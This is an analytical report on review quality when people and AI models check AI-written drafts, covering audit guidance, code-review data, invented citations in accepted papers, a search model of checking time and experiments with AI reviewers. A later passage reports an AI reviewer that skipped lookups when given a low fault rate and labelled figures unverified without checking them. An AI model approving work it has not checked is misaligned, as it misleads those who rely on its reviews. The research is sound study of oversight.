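Auditors have to decide what a completed review proves. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Those auditors often test "management review controls", such as a manager's monthly comparison of actual results with the budget, to see whether these controls would prevent or detect errors in the accounts.

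The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns auditors that verifying a review's sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself" about whether the review is effective. A signature shows who approved the accounts, but not what that person compared or how large a discrepancy would have prompted a query. The PCAOB's staff told auditors to gather evidence of how the review was designed and operated.

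They also described what makes a review precise enough to rely on. Comparing revenue by location or product line is normally more precise than comparing total revenue, because an overstatement in one place can hide an understatement in another. This is another reason to ask about each emissions figure separately. A procedure intended to detect errors is also generally more precise than one that only identifies and explains differences.

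The alert also discusses walkthroughs, in which an auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the financial records, using the same documents as the company's staff and sometimes repeating their work. A manager could check an approved brief similarly by opening the tables named on the review form and comparing the headings. This takes a few minutes if the reviewer wrote down "market-based, 44,000" and the table number. If the reviewer only signed, the manager has nothing to repeat and has to review the brief from the beginning.

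The alert also reminds auditors that they can't infer that a control works merely because their other tests found no misstatements. The accounts may have been right to begin with, or the tests may have missed errors. Anyone who judges a review process by the absence of known problems faces the same difficulty.

### Approvals in a software company

Software teams keep unusually detailed records of their reviews. A developer proposes a code change as a "pull request", and the team merges it into the shared code after someone, usually a colleague, approves it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI tools should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

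By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times the earlier level, but the company had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI bots rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the number of pull requests had tripled, these percentages understate the increase in code that got through without a human comment. The table converts them into counts for every 100 pull requests at the start, assuming that the earlier percentages describe early 2025.

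| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | about 145 |
| None | 11 | about 100 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

By these rough figures, reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number they approved without comment nearly tripled, and the number with no human review rose about ninefold.

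A code approval records a decision and a time, but not whether the reviewer ran the code or compared it with what the customer had asked for. Comments don't show whether the approval was a rubber stamp either, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and find nothing to say, or comment only on the name of a variable without checking the code.

The company's usual indicators of quality hardly moved. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that the team accepts, drifted down from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, known as reverts, declined slightly. These figures would look much the same if reviewers had largely stopped checking, so they don't show that review was still working.

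A software team that approves everything will have a high merge rate, but so will a team that finds many faults and has them fixed, because the corrected pull requests still merge. The merge rate therefore reflects few of the faults that reviewers catch and none of the ones they miss.

Reverts come closer to measuring misses, but a revert happens only if somebody notices the fault after the merge and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Suppose that in each of two teams, 10 of every 100 changes contain a serious fault. The first team's reviewers catch six of them, and two of the remaining four are noticed later and lead to reverts. The second team's reviewers catch none, and only two of the ten are ever noticed and lead to reverts. Both teams revert 2% of their changes, but the escape rate (the share of reviewed items that still contain a fault when they leave review) is 4%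 in the first team and 10% in the second.

Flat rates are compatible with two explanations. Faults may well become harder to discover when fewer people read the code, which would keep reverts low even as review weakens. Alternatively, the AI-written code may have had fewer faults than the code it replaced, in which case the company could have reviewed it less without letting more faults through.

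He and colleagues also looked for other signs of trouble. Developers who submitted AI-labelled pull requests were more likely to submit a bug fix within a week, but also more likely to submit a new feature, and the two increases differed by only 0.3 percentage points. The researchers interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, and acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

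He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and after the target was announced, they also drew about 9% more human comments. This counts against the idea that reviewers approved code with little scrutiny because an AI had written it. Review may have declined more because of the volume of work than because of automation bias. However, the company decided which pull requests to label, so the two kinds may have differed in other ways.

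Evidence from open-source projects on human review of AI-assisted code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Humans typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traces of AI use than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people accounted for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests produced by a human and an AI together closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than even core members' work. One would expect them to get more scrutiny, since these contributors know the code less well.

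### Invented references in accepted papers

Anyone can check whether a cited work exists after a paper is published, so invented references help show what reviewers let through. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. Its software flagged references it could not find on the web or in academic databases, and its staff then examined each flagged reference.

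*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses GPTZero's list of 100 fabricated references in 53 papers. GPTZero itself counts 51 papers. Three to five expert reviewers had assessed each paper. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding many such cases, but others can look up the references on its list.

Fortune (2026) reports that a few of the invented references named "John Smith" and "Jane Doe" as authors, which a reviewer could have questioned from the page alone. Others combined parts of several real papers under a believable title, or cited a real paper with an author added or removed. A reviewer could recognise those only by searching for the cited work.

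The NeurIPS board told Fortune that reviewers in 2025 "were instructed to flag hallucinations", meaning content made up by an AI system. A reviewer can follow this instruction without opening any references. One who looked up all fifty of a paper's references and found them sound would submit the same review as one who looked up none, because neither would have anything to flag. It is unclear whether the review form also had a field that required opening a reference.

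The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set out some of its reviewers' duties in its 2026 policy on language models, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). ICML expected reviewers to read the entire body of a paper, but not necessarily the appendices, and held them responsible for any invented content in their own reviews. The policy did not mention opening the paper's references.

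Kim and colleagues also found that many reviewers ignore instructions that are hard to enforce. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of respondents who were not allowed to use a language model said they had used one. The true share could be higher or lower, because respondents may not be typical and some may have concealed their use. An instruction to look for invented references is at least as hard to enforce as that ban when the form doesn't ask reviewers to record what they looked up.

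Even a question that did require a lookup would miss many invented references if it covered only a few per paper. The affected NeurIPS papers had about two invented references each. If a paper lists 50 references, two of them invented, a reviewer who opens three at random has about a 12% chance of opening an invented one. With four reviewers choosing separately, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 39%. Reviewers could improve these odds by opening the references that support the paper's main claims, but only if the invented ones are among them. Software can search for every reference, as GPTZero's did, so that reviewers can focus on whether the real ones support what the paper says.

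Official reports have had the same problem. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the federal employment department, after an academic noticed that it cited works that did not exist. A corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a language model. It is unclear what reviewers at the firm or the department had to confirm before they accepted the original. If either had required a reviewer to copy a sentence from each cited work, the reviewer could not have done so for the works that did not exist.

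The NeurIPS cases are weak evidence of how often reviewers miss invented references. About 1.1% of the scanned papers contained a confirmed invention, which is an estimate of the escape rate for this one fault. But GPTZero scanned only accepted papers, so the scan doesn't show how many affected papers reviewers caught, which is needed to calculate the share they missed. Reviewers may have rejected anywhere from none to hundreds for this reason. Authors also revise their papers after acceptance, so they may have added some of the inventions after review.

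*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports that about 300 papers at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics contained invented references, with a sharp rise in 2025. It concentrates on accepted papers because rejected ones are generally not public. The paper suggests that time pressure and heavy workloads may keep reviewers from verifying references, but restricted access to the reviews prevented further investigation.

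Researchers can calculate a miss rate if they plant the fault themselves. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. That is a miss rate of almost 99%, though it comes from a single experiment that didn't involve invented references. Researchers can't calculate a miss rate from the counts of known problems at the software company or at NeurIPS, because nobody knows how many faults remain undiscovered.

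Observations of routine work also don't show whether different questions would have produced better reviews, because nurses, pilots, developers and peer reviewers answered whatever their organisations asked. If a hospital that requires independent checks has fewer errors than one that doesn't, the reason could be its staffing, its patients or the seriousness of its managers. Organisations could find out which questions work better by assigning them at random. ICML has shown that this is practical during live reviewing by randomly assigning some of its papers and reviewers to one of two policies on language models and comparing the results. A conference could assign two versions of a question about references in the same way, then search every submission, including rejected papers, for invented references.

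## Review quality and speed under a deadline: models and timed studies

Most reviewers have a deadline, and a question that requires them to check a source takes longer to answer than one they can answer by ticking a box. Whether the slower question is worthwhile depends on how many more faults it helps them find in the time available. A simple model of searching can be used to calculate this, and some experiments have imposed time limits on people using AI advice.

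### How long to search for a fault

In the 1940s and 1950s Bernard Koopman, a mathematician who worked for the US Navy, studied how to search for something that may not be there, such as a ship in a stretch of sea. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, applies Koopman's results to people who check AI drafts.

Suppose a draft contains one fault, and a reviewer who hasn't found it yet is equally likely to find it in any minute of looking. The chance of finding it within *V* minutes is then

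1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*)

where e is about 2.718 and *κ* (the Greek letter kappa) is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. If *κ* is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of faults within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15. Each additional five minutes finds 63% of whatever is left, so the gains shrink.

The best time to stop depends on three other quantities. The fault rate, *q*, is the share of drafts that arrive with a fault. The repair time, *R*, is how long it takes to fix a fault found in review. The downstream loss, *c*, is the time people lose later if the fault escapes review, and it is larger than *R*.

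After *V* minutes, the chance that a draft contains a fault the reviewer hasn't found is *q* × e^(−*V*/*κ*). The chance of finding it in the next minute is about 1/*κ* of that, and finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes, because somebody repairs the fault now instead of dealing with the consequences later. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute:

*q* × e^(−*V*/*κ*) × (*c* − *R*)/*κ* > 1

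The reviewer should stop when the left side has fallen to 1. If *q*† stands for *κ*/(*c* − *R*), solving for *V* gives the best checking time:

*V* = *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If *q* is below *q*†, the formula gives a negative time, which means that checking isn't worth the time it takes.

Suppose that 10% of drafts are faulty, a fault takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and an escaped fault leads to a loss of 600 minutes. Then *q*† is 5/590, or 0.85%, and the best checking time is 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12.3 minutes. After that much checking, 0.85% of drafts still have an undetected fault.

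The escape rate equals *q*† because the reviewer stops when the remaining risk has fallen to the level at which another minute of checking is no longer worthwhile, and that level does not depend on how many drafts were faulty at the start. If the AI system improves until only 2% of its drafts are faulty, the best checking time falls to 4.3 minutes, but 0.85% of drafts still escape with a fault. As Lijo points out, a better AI system shortens this reviewer's work without lowering the escape rate, until the fault rate drops below *q*† and checking stops.

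The formula also gives an economic explanation for rubber-stamping. The 600 minutes include everyone's time, and most of the loss may fall on people other than the reviewer. If the reviewer would personally lose only 60 minutes and considers only their own time, *q*† is 5/50, or 10%. That equals the fault rate, so their best checking time is zero. A reviewer who is perfectly informed about the AI system could therefore still approve every draft unread.

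### A five-minute deadline

Suppose the reviewer has only 5 minutes per draft. The table compares this 5-minute review with other ways of reviewing the same drafts. The total cost is the sum of checking, repairs and the expected downstream loss.

| Review of each draft | Checking time | Drafts that escape with a fault | Total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes | 10% | 60 minutes |
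| Five-minute deadline | 5 minutes | 3.7% | 27.7 minutes |
| Best time without a deadline | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 18.3 minutes |
| Five-minute deadline, faults take half as long to find | 5 minutes | 1.35% | 14.0 minutes |

The deadline saves about 7 minutes of checking per draft but adds about 17 minutes of later losses. A manager who measures only review time will miss those losses.

The last row shows the possible effect of a good question. Asking for each figure's table and Scope 2 definition directs the reviewer to where the fault would show. If that halves *κ* to 2.5 minutes, the share of drafts that still contain a fault after a 5-minute review falls from 3.7% to 1.35%. The total cost is then lower than that of a 12-minute review without the question.

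Filling in the form also takes time. With *κ* at 2.5 minutes, a reviewer finds as many faults in 2.5 minutes as they would otherwise find in 5, so the question is still worth asking if writing down the answers takes less than 2.5 minutes. A form with forty boxes could easily take longer.

No experiment has measured how much a fact-requesting question reduces *κ*, so the halving is an assumption. Lijo predicts that making AI output easier to verify would reduce both escaped faults and total time, but does not test this.

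Suppose the number of drafts per reviewer doubles, roughly as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied, and review time per draft falls from 10 minutes to 5. By the same arithmetic, the escape rate rises from 1.35% to 3.7%. Because there are also twice as many drafts, the number of faulty ones that get through rises more than fivefold.

### Dividing 500 minutes among 100 drafts

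A team with a fixed amount of review time can check every draft briefly or some drafts thoroughly. Suppose it has 500 minutes for 100 drafts, ten of which are faulty, and *κ* is 5 minutes.

If reviewers spend 5 minutes on each draft, they miss about 3.7 faulty drafts. If they spend 10 minutes on each draft in a random half and approve the rest unread, they miss 5.7, with 5 in the unread half and 0.7 in the half they read. Spreading the time works better because reviewers find more in the first minutes on a draft than in later ones.

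The answer changes if the team knows which drafts are riskier. Suppose half of them have a 19% fault rate, perhaps because they combine figures from several sources, and the other half have a 1% fault rate. There are still ten faulty drafts, and spending 5 minutes on every draft still lets 3.7 escape. Spending 10 minutes on each risky draft and none on the others lets only 1.8 escape.

This is the best possible division of the 500 minutes, because even after 10 minutes of review, a risky draft has a 2.6% chance of containing an undiscovered fault, compared with 1% for a draft nobody has opened. Koopman's rule is to spend the next minute where the reviewer is most likely to find a fault. If faults are equally easy to find in all the drafts, the next minute goes to the draft with the highest remaining risk. A team can apply the same rule to the figures within one brief, giving more weight to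 those where an error would do more damage.

However, the team has to be fairly good at predicting risk. Leaving half of the drafts unread beats spending 5 minutes on every draft only if at least 73% of the faulty drafts are in the half that reviewers check. A less certain team should check every draft but spend more time on the risky ones. If exactly 73% of the faulty drafts are in the risky half, spending 7.5 minutes on each draft in that half and 2.5 on each of the others lets about 3.3 faulty drafts through, compared with 3.7 for either simpler plan.

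### Where the search model breaks down

The calculations assume that each draft has at most one important fault, that every repair works, that reviewers never raise false alarms, and that they decide in advance how long to look.

Deciding in advance makes little difference. In the example, Lijo found that under the best plan, 0.77% of drafts get through with a fault if reviewers stop as soon as they find the fault, compared with 0.85% if they don't.

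The assumption about steady searching matters more. It treats the reviewer like someone scanning the sea, who can look for an hour and still miss the ship. But a reviewer who compares nine figures with nine source entries, one by one, will eventually finish. If each comparison takes equally long and always reveals any error present, the share of faults found rises in a straight line until the list is complete. Checking half of every draft then finds as many faults, on average, as checking a random half of the drafts completely, so spreading the time across all drafts has no advantage.

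The time it takes to open a source can reverse the advantage of briefly reviewing every draft. A reviewer may need several minutes to find and open the company's report before searching it. If that takes 3 minutes, a 5-minute review leaves only 2 for searching, and 6.7 of the ten faulty drafts go undetected. If the reviewer instead spends 10 minutes on each of a random half of the drafts, 6.2 go undetected. With these numbers, reviewing half the drafts for twice as long becomes better once opening the source takes more than about two and a half minutes. An organisation can avoid much of this delay by linking each figure to its source, as long as the reviewer still has to read the heading there.

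Extra time doesn't help reviewers find some faults. If half of all faults are like the Scope 2 error, which a reviewer can't find from the brief alone, 5% of drafts will pass review with a fault however long the reviewer spends reading. The formula applies only to faults that the reviewer's method of checking can reveal, which is a reason to settle what the reviewer must answer before setting the time limit.

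The model leaves out false alarms, which waste people's time, so it may make long reviews look better than they are. The model is therefore more useful for comparing plans than for setting a timetable, especially since nobody has measured *κ* for ordinary office reviews.

### Faster and worse

The reviewer in these calculations knows the fault rate, but real reviewers have to guess it. Lijo describes two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in 6. Measured by time alone, the second analyst saves 28 minutes more, but someone else will have to deal with the two wrong figures.

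The formula puts a price on this. Suppose 10% of drafts are faulty, but the reviewer believes that only 1% are. They check for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of drafts escape with a fault instead of 0.85%. Including repairs, the reviewer's own work takes about 12 minutes less per draft. The additional faults cost about 46 minutes later, so the organisation loses 33.5 minutes overall. If *m* is the factor by which the reviewer underestimates the fault rate, and the reviewer still does some checking, the loss is

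*κ*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

Overestimating the fault rate does much less harm than underestimating it. A reviewer who believes the rate is ten times its true level wastes about 7 minutes per draft. The formula understates this harm because it omits the false alarms that a suspicious reviewer might raise.

The exact figures depend on the search model, but Lijo proves that the direction is the same for any relationship between time and detection. A reviewer who underestimates the fault rate, but otherwise chooses the best review time, will check for no longer than a well-informed reviewer and let through at least as many faults. In the preprint, Lijo tests this only on AI reviewers and reports no new data on people.

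A team can replace the guess by auditing drafts, but it would have to examine 352 drafts of the same kind and find no faults. Only then could it be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 0.85%, the level below which checking is no longer worthwhile.

The best-known case of people working faster and worse with AI comes from an experiment with consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, first circulated in 2023. The consultants used OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the results are now mainly of interest for how people responded to a persuasive but unreliable assistant. On tasks that GPT-4 handled well, consultants with access to it worked about 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers also chose a task that looked similar but that GPT-4 handled badly. Lijo gives these results for it:

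| Consultants' access to AI | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

Consultants who got the overview saved 11.5 minutes on average, but their error rate rose by 24.5 percentage points. That is about 47 minutes saved per additional error, so GPT-4 was worth using on this task only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to discover and undo. That seems very unlikely for a client's business decision.

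The results are consistent with over-trust but do not establish it. The comparison group had no AI, so the study does not show how consultants with an accurate view of GPT-4's reliability would have done. Participants may also have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment harms no client. Telling some participants how often GPT-4 failed on the task would have helped separate these explanations.

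### What people do with more or less time

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) directly tested whether extra time helps people reject bad AI advice. In the study, 47 online workers trained to predict whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student. They were told that an AI was 85% accurate, then judged 36 cases with its prediction in view. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case and could not move on early. Cases with the same time limit were grouped into blocks, which appeared in random order.

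In eight cases the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, so the facts on the screen gave people a reason to disagree. People rejected 48% of these predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The trend is statistically significant but imprecise. The increase over those 15 seconds could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

On the other 28 cases, people disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, however long they had. Extra time seems to have helped them recognise the planted errors without making them more likely to disagree in general. But judging by the AI's overall accuracy, about seven of those 28 predictions were also wrong, and people seldom disagreed with them even after 25 seconds. In many of those cases, the facts on the screen probably supported the AI, as when a student with a good record fails anyway, so more time would not have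 helped people find the error.

The gain was also smaller than the search formula would suggest. If people find 48% of errors in 10 seconds, they should find about 80% in 25 seconds, but the participants rejected only 67%. The shortfall could be due to chance, since there were so few participants, or some of them may have been unable to recognise certain errors however long they looked.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of how a deadline affected 316 people. Participants had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of logical rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the participants saw two timers, one for the whole session and one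 that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. The timers created pressure, but nothing happened if a participant took longer than 60 seconds.

| When people saw the AI's recommendation | Timers shown | Seconds per alien | Overreliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | No | 76 | 41% | 77% |
| Immediately | Yes | 41 | 59% | 74% |
| After giving their own answer | No | 79 | 36% | 79% |
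| After giving their own answer | Yes | 55 | 44% | 76% |

Overreliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or inferior. Overreliance rose significantly under time pressure among people who saw the recommendation immediately. Their accuracy barely changed, partly because agreeing quickly was the right choice for most aliens.

The difference is larger per hour because people with timers work faster. At these speeds, they would get through about 88 aliens an hour instead of 47, and would accept roughly 21 wrong or inferior recommendations instead of 8.

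Under time pressure, having people answer before they saw the recommendation led to significantly less overreliance but took an extra 14 seconds per alien. Without the timers, the two designs did not differ significantly in time or overreliance. A forcing prompt may therefore help more when reviewers are in a hurry, though managers will also be most tempted to remove it then.

Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the recommendation immediately gives the better trade-off under time pressure, since it was faster and about as accurate. That conclusion is reasonable if a miss does no more harm than a false alarm.

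In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the researchers alternated five-minute periods with and without timers. People who had worked under time pressure stayed fast when the timers were removed. They may have become better at the puzzles, but habits formed during a rush may also outlast it. If an organisation relaxes its checks for one deadline, reviewers may not return to the old standard afterwards.

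There is less evidence from experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate in view. They judged half of the images under time pressure. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert changed a correct assessment to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

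Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and led the experts to give the AI's estimate more weight. With 28 experts and 20 images, 7% is only about 39 reversals, too few to rule out a moderate effect on frequency. Some might have happened without the AI, because people often give different estimates when they judge the same image twice. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

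Deadlines can reduce reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues cite research by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less, presumably because they had no time to change their minds. The effect of a deadline therefore depends on which answer the reviewer already has when time runs out. If the reviewer has the draft's answer, a deadline makes approval more likely.

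### Giving doubtful drafts more time

In a second experiment, with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues tried a version of the plan that gives risky drafts more time. Some participants got 25 seconds for predictions in which the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds for the rest. Others got about 17.5 seconds for every prediction, or either 10 or 25 seconds at random. One group got the time based on confidence and also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low.

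The plan had little effect on overall accuracy, which was between 61% and 62% in every group. The one clear improvement was in cases where the AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low. People who got extra time and saw the confidence level were right in 44% of these cases, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups with AI advice. Extra time without the confidence level brought almost no benefit. No group saw the confidence level without extra time, so the confidence level may account for the whole improvement.

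People with no AI advice were right on 62% of the same cases. They had the same 25 seconds as the group with extra time, so that group was less accurate because it saw the AI's wrong prediction, and the extra time did not remove the prediction's influence.

The plan also had an unexpected drawback. People who got only 10 seconds for high-confidence predictions agreed with them less often than people who had more time on average, even though most of these predictions were right. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending longer on the AI's weakest predictions made it seem less reliable than it was. The calculation in which 1.8 faulty drafts get through instead of 3.7 assumes that reviewers search equally well under either plan, and this experiment gives some reason to doubt that. It also suggests telling reviewers why a draft deserves extra time.

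### How review limits the time saved

Review time also limits how much an organisation can gain from faster AI systems. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including legal, financial and medical ones. For the 220 tasks in its public set, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess an AI system's version.

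If a task takes an expert 404 minutes without AI, and an expert reviews every AI draft for 109 minutes, the work can be at most about 3.7 times as fast (404/109), even if the AI takes no time and every draft is perfect. OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per draft, which lowers the limit to about 3.6.

The actual saving was much smaller because many drafts weren't good enough. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's in 39% of comparisons, and Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that the expert would redo the task from the beginning in the other 61%. The average time per task is then 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so experts using GPT-5 would be only 1.12 times as fast as those working without AI. With the weaker GPT-4o, the same procedure was slower than working alone.

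These assumptions are unfavorable to GPT-5. A draft can be usable even if the expert's own version is better, and experts could repair many drafts instead of starting again. If repairs took no time, the speed-up would reach the limit of about 3.6, so the true value for this procedure probably lies between 1.12 and 3.6.

Faster review becomes more valuable as the drafts improve. The table uses the study's formula and GPT-5's drafting time to show what would happen if experts could review just as well in half the time.

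| Share of drafts the expert can use | Speed-up with 109 minutes of review | Speed-up with 54.5 minutes of review |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1.12 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 100% | 3.6 | 6.8 |

Review is a small part of the total time when most drafts need redoing, but it takes up most of the time that remains when nearly all drafts are usable. Managers then have the strongest reason to shorten it. A question that leads the reviewer to the evidence sooner could save some of that time without letting more faults through. Skipping the source also saves time, so managers can't tell from a timesheet whether reviewers found the evidence faster or didn't check it.

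The 109 minutes is only a rough estimate of ordinary review time, because the study measured how long graders took to compare pieces of work and justify their rankings. An office reviewer usually has one draft and no expert's version to compare it with. The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every bad draft, but graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

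They also left out the time spent reviewing people's work, though many organisations require such reviews. If each of these reviews also takes 109 minutes, and tasks the expert redoes are reviewed too, GPT-5's speed-up rises from 1.12 to about 1.2 and the limit from 3.6 to about 4.5.

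## Experiments in which an AI model is the reviewer

Many organisations, including the software company that He and colleagues studied, now have AI models review work by other AI models. AI reviewers are also convenient for research because, unlike a person, a model can review the same draft many times without remembering it. An experimenter can also change one sentence of the model's instructions and count every source it opens.

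We need further evidence before applying these results to people. A model doesn't get bored after checking many figures or worry about offending a colleague, and it may follow arithmetic in its instructions that a person would ignore. But the experiments can help identify ideas worth trying on people, and they are also useful because many AI reviewers are already in use.

### Counting the sources a reviewer opens

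In October 2026, Lijo tested part of the checking model on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. Claude reviewed short briefs that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. The companies had filed their accounts after Claude's training data was collected, so it could not have learned the correct figures in advance.

Each faulty brief contained one planted error, such as two swapped digits or a figure from an earlier period. The reviewer could consult the accounts only through a lookup tool that showed one line of one company's statement at a time, so the number of lookups measured exactly how much the reviewer checked.

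In the first test the reviewer had a fixed number of lookups, with 25 faulty briefs for each number:

| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The 0% is partly due to the scoring. An error counted as caught only if the reviewer replaced it with the right value, which it could hardly do without the accounts. The 32% compares with about 15% for a single lookup at random, so the reviewer was getting some clues from the brief about where to look. For example, when the planted error was another company's figure, the same number appeared twice. Reviewers with at least one lookup caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

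In the other tests, the reviewer could choose how many figures to check. Its instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours per missed error. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs are faulty. When the instructions gave the true fault rate, the model followed this arithmetic closely. At a rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in three-quarters of its reviews, and at 10% or more, it always checked all nine. It rarely checked only some of the figures, although even one lookup would have caught a useful share of the errors.

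Lijo then gave the model a false rate. The model reviewed the same 40 briefs under three sets of instructions, and 12 of them (30%) were faulty.

| Fault rate in the instructions | Average lookups | Briefs that went out with a wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, the true rate | about 9 | 0 |
| 3% | 1.85 | 9 (22.5%) |
| 3%, with an instruction to treat the record as unverified | 2.05 | 7 (17.5%) |

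With the false rate, the reviewer missed 9 of the 12 faulty briefs, though it had not become worse at recognising errors. Across all three sets of instructions, it corrected the error all 20 times it opened a line that exposed it, and all 16 misses came from reviews in which it opened no such line. For this reviewer, a question that guaranteed it would open such a line would have been enough.

The experiment used one model and gave it the costs in its instructions, so the results can't show how a reviewer would behave if it had to estimate them. The planted errors were also simple, unlike the mixed definitions in the Scope 2 brief.

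### Warning an AI reviewer

The instruction to treat the record as unverified had little effect. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the model described the 3% figure as unverified but did not look anything up. The difference between 9 and 7 faulty briefs is too small to count as an improvement.

The warning may have failed because it cast doubt on the 3% fault rate without supplying another estimate. At 3%, the expected loss from skipping the check is 18 minutes, which is less than the 27 minutes needed to check everything. A model that kept using 3% because it had no better estimate would still skip the check and add a disclaimer. An instruction to look up all nine figures would not have depended on the fault rate.

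Leaving out the reassuring number might also have worked. In a separate test, the reviewer had no information about the drafts' reliability and checked every figure in all 20 briefs. Lijo cites two other studies with similar findings. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that removing misleading background information led AI code reviewers to catch more faults again, but warning them to disregard it did not. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that earlier scores continued to influence AI judges even when the judges were told to ignore them. An organisation can easily keep the drafting system's track record, and any earlier reviewer's verdict, out of the reviewer's instructions.

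Another kind of warning tells the reviewer that it may have missed something. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and compared ten ways of having AI models review them. The lowest overall score came from telling a model that had just reviewed a piece that it may have missed something, and asking it to check everything again. The repeat review found 23% of the planted errors, and 21% of its objections matched one. When the same model reviewed a piece once in a new conversation, it found 27% of the errors, and 32% of its objections matched one.

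The message also asked the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, so it may have left out errors it had already reported. The two arrangements differed in other ways too, since one took place in the conversation that had produced the draft. But the result does not support the common habit of asking a model "Are you sure?" Like a human reviewer under pressure to find something, a model may raise more objections without finding more faults.

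### Copying a figure without checking it

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, found that it isn't enough for a form to make the reviewer write down the right figure, although Lijo's reviewer always corrected an error once it had that figure. In each task, a model reviewed another AI agent's choice among seven policies. A table listed how far each policy was from the wishes of several imaginary parties. The right choice was the policy with the smallest total distance among those that stayed within a limit for one protected party.

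The reviewers were Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, two fairly small models that anyone can download. They had to record the protected party's figures for the originally chosen policy and for the one they recommended. In one variation, they also had to copy the recommended policy's total distance, the figure that determines which permitted policy is best.

| Reviewer | Best policy chosen, without copying the total (of 288) | Best policy chosen, with copying (of 288) |
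|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 23 | 17 |
| Mistral | 24 | 34 |

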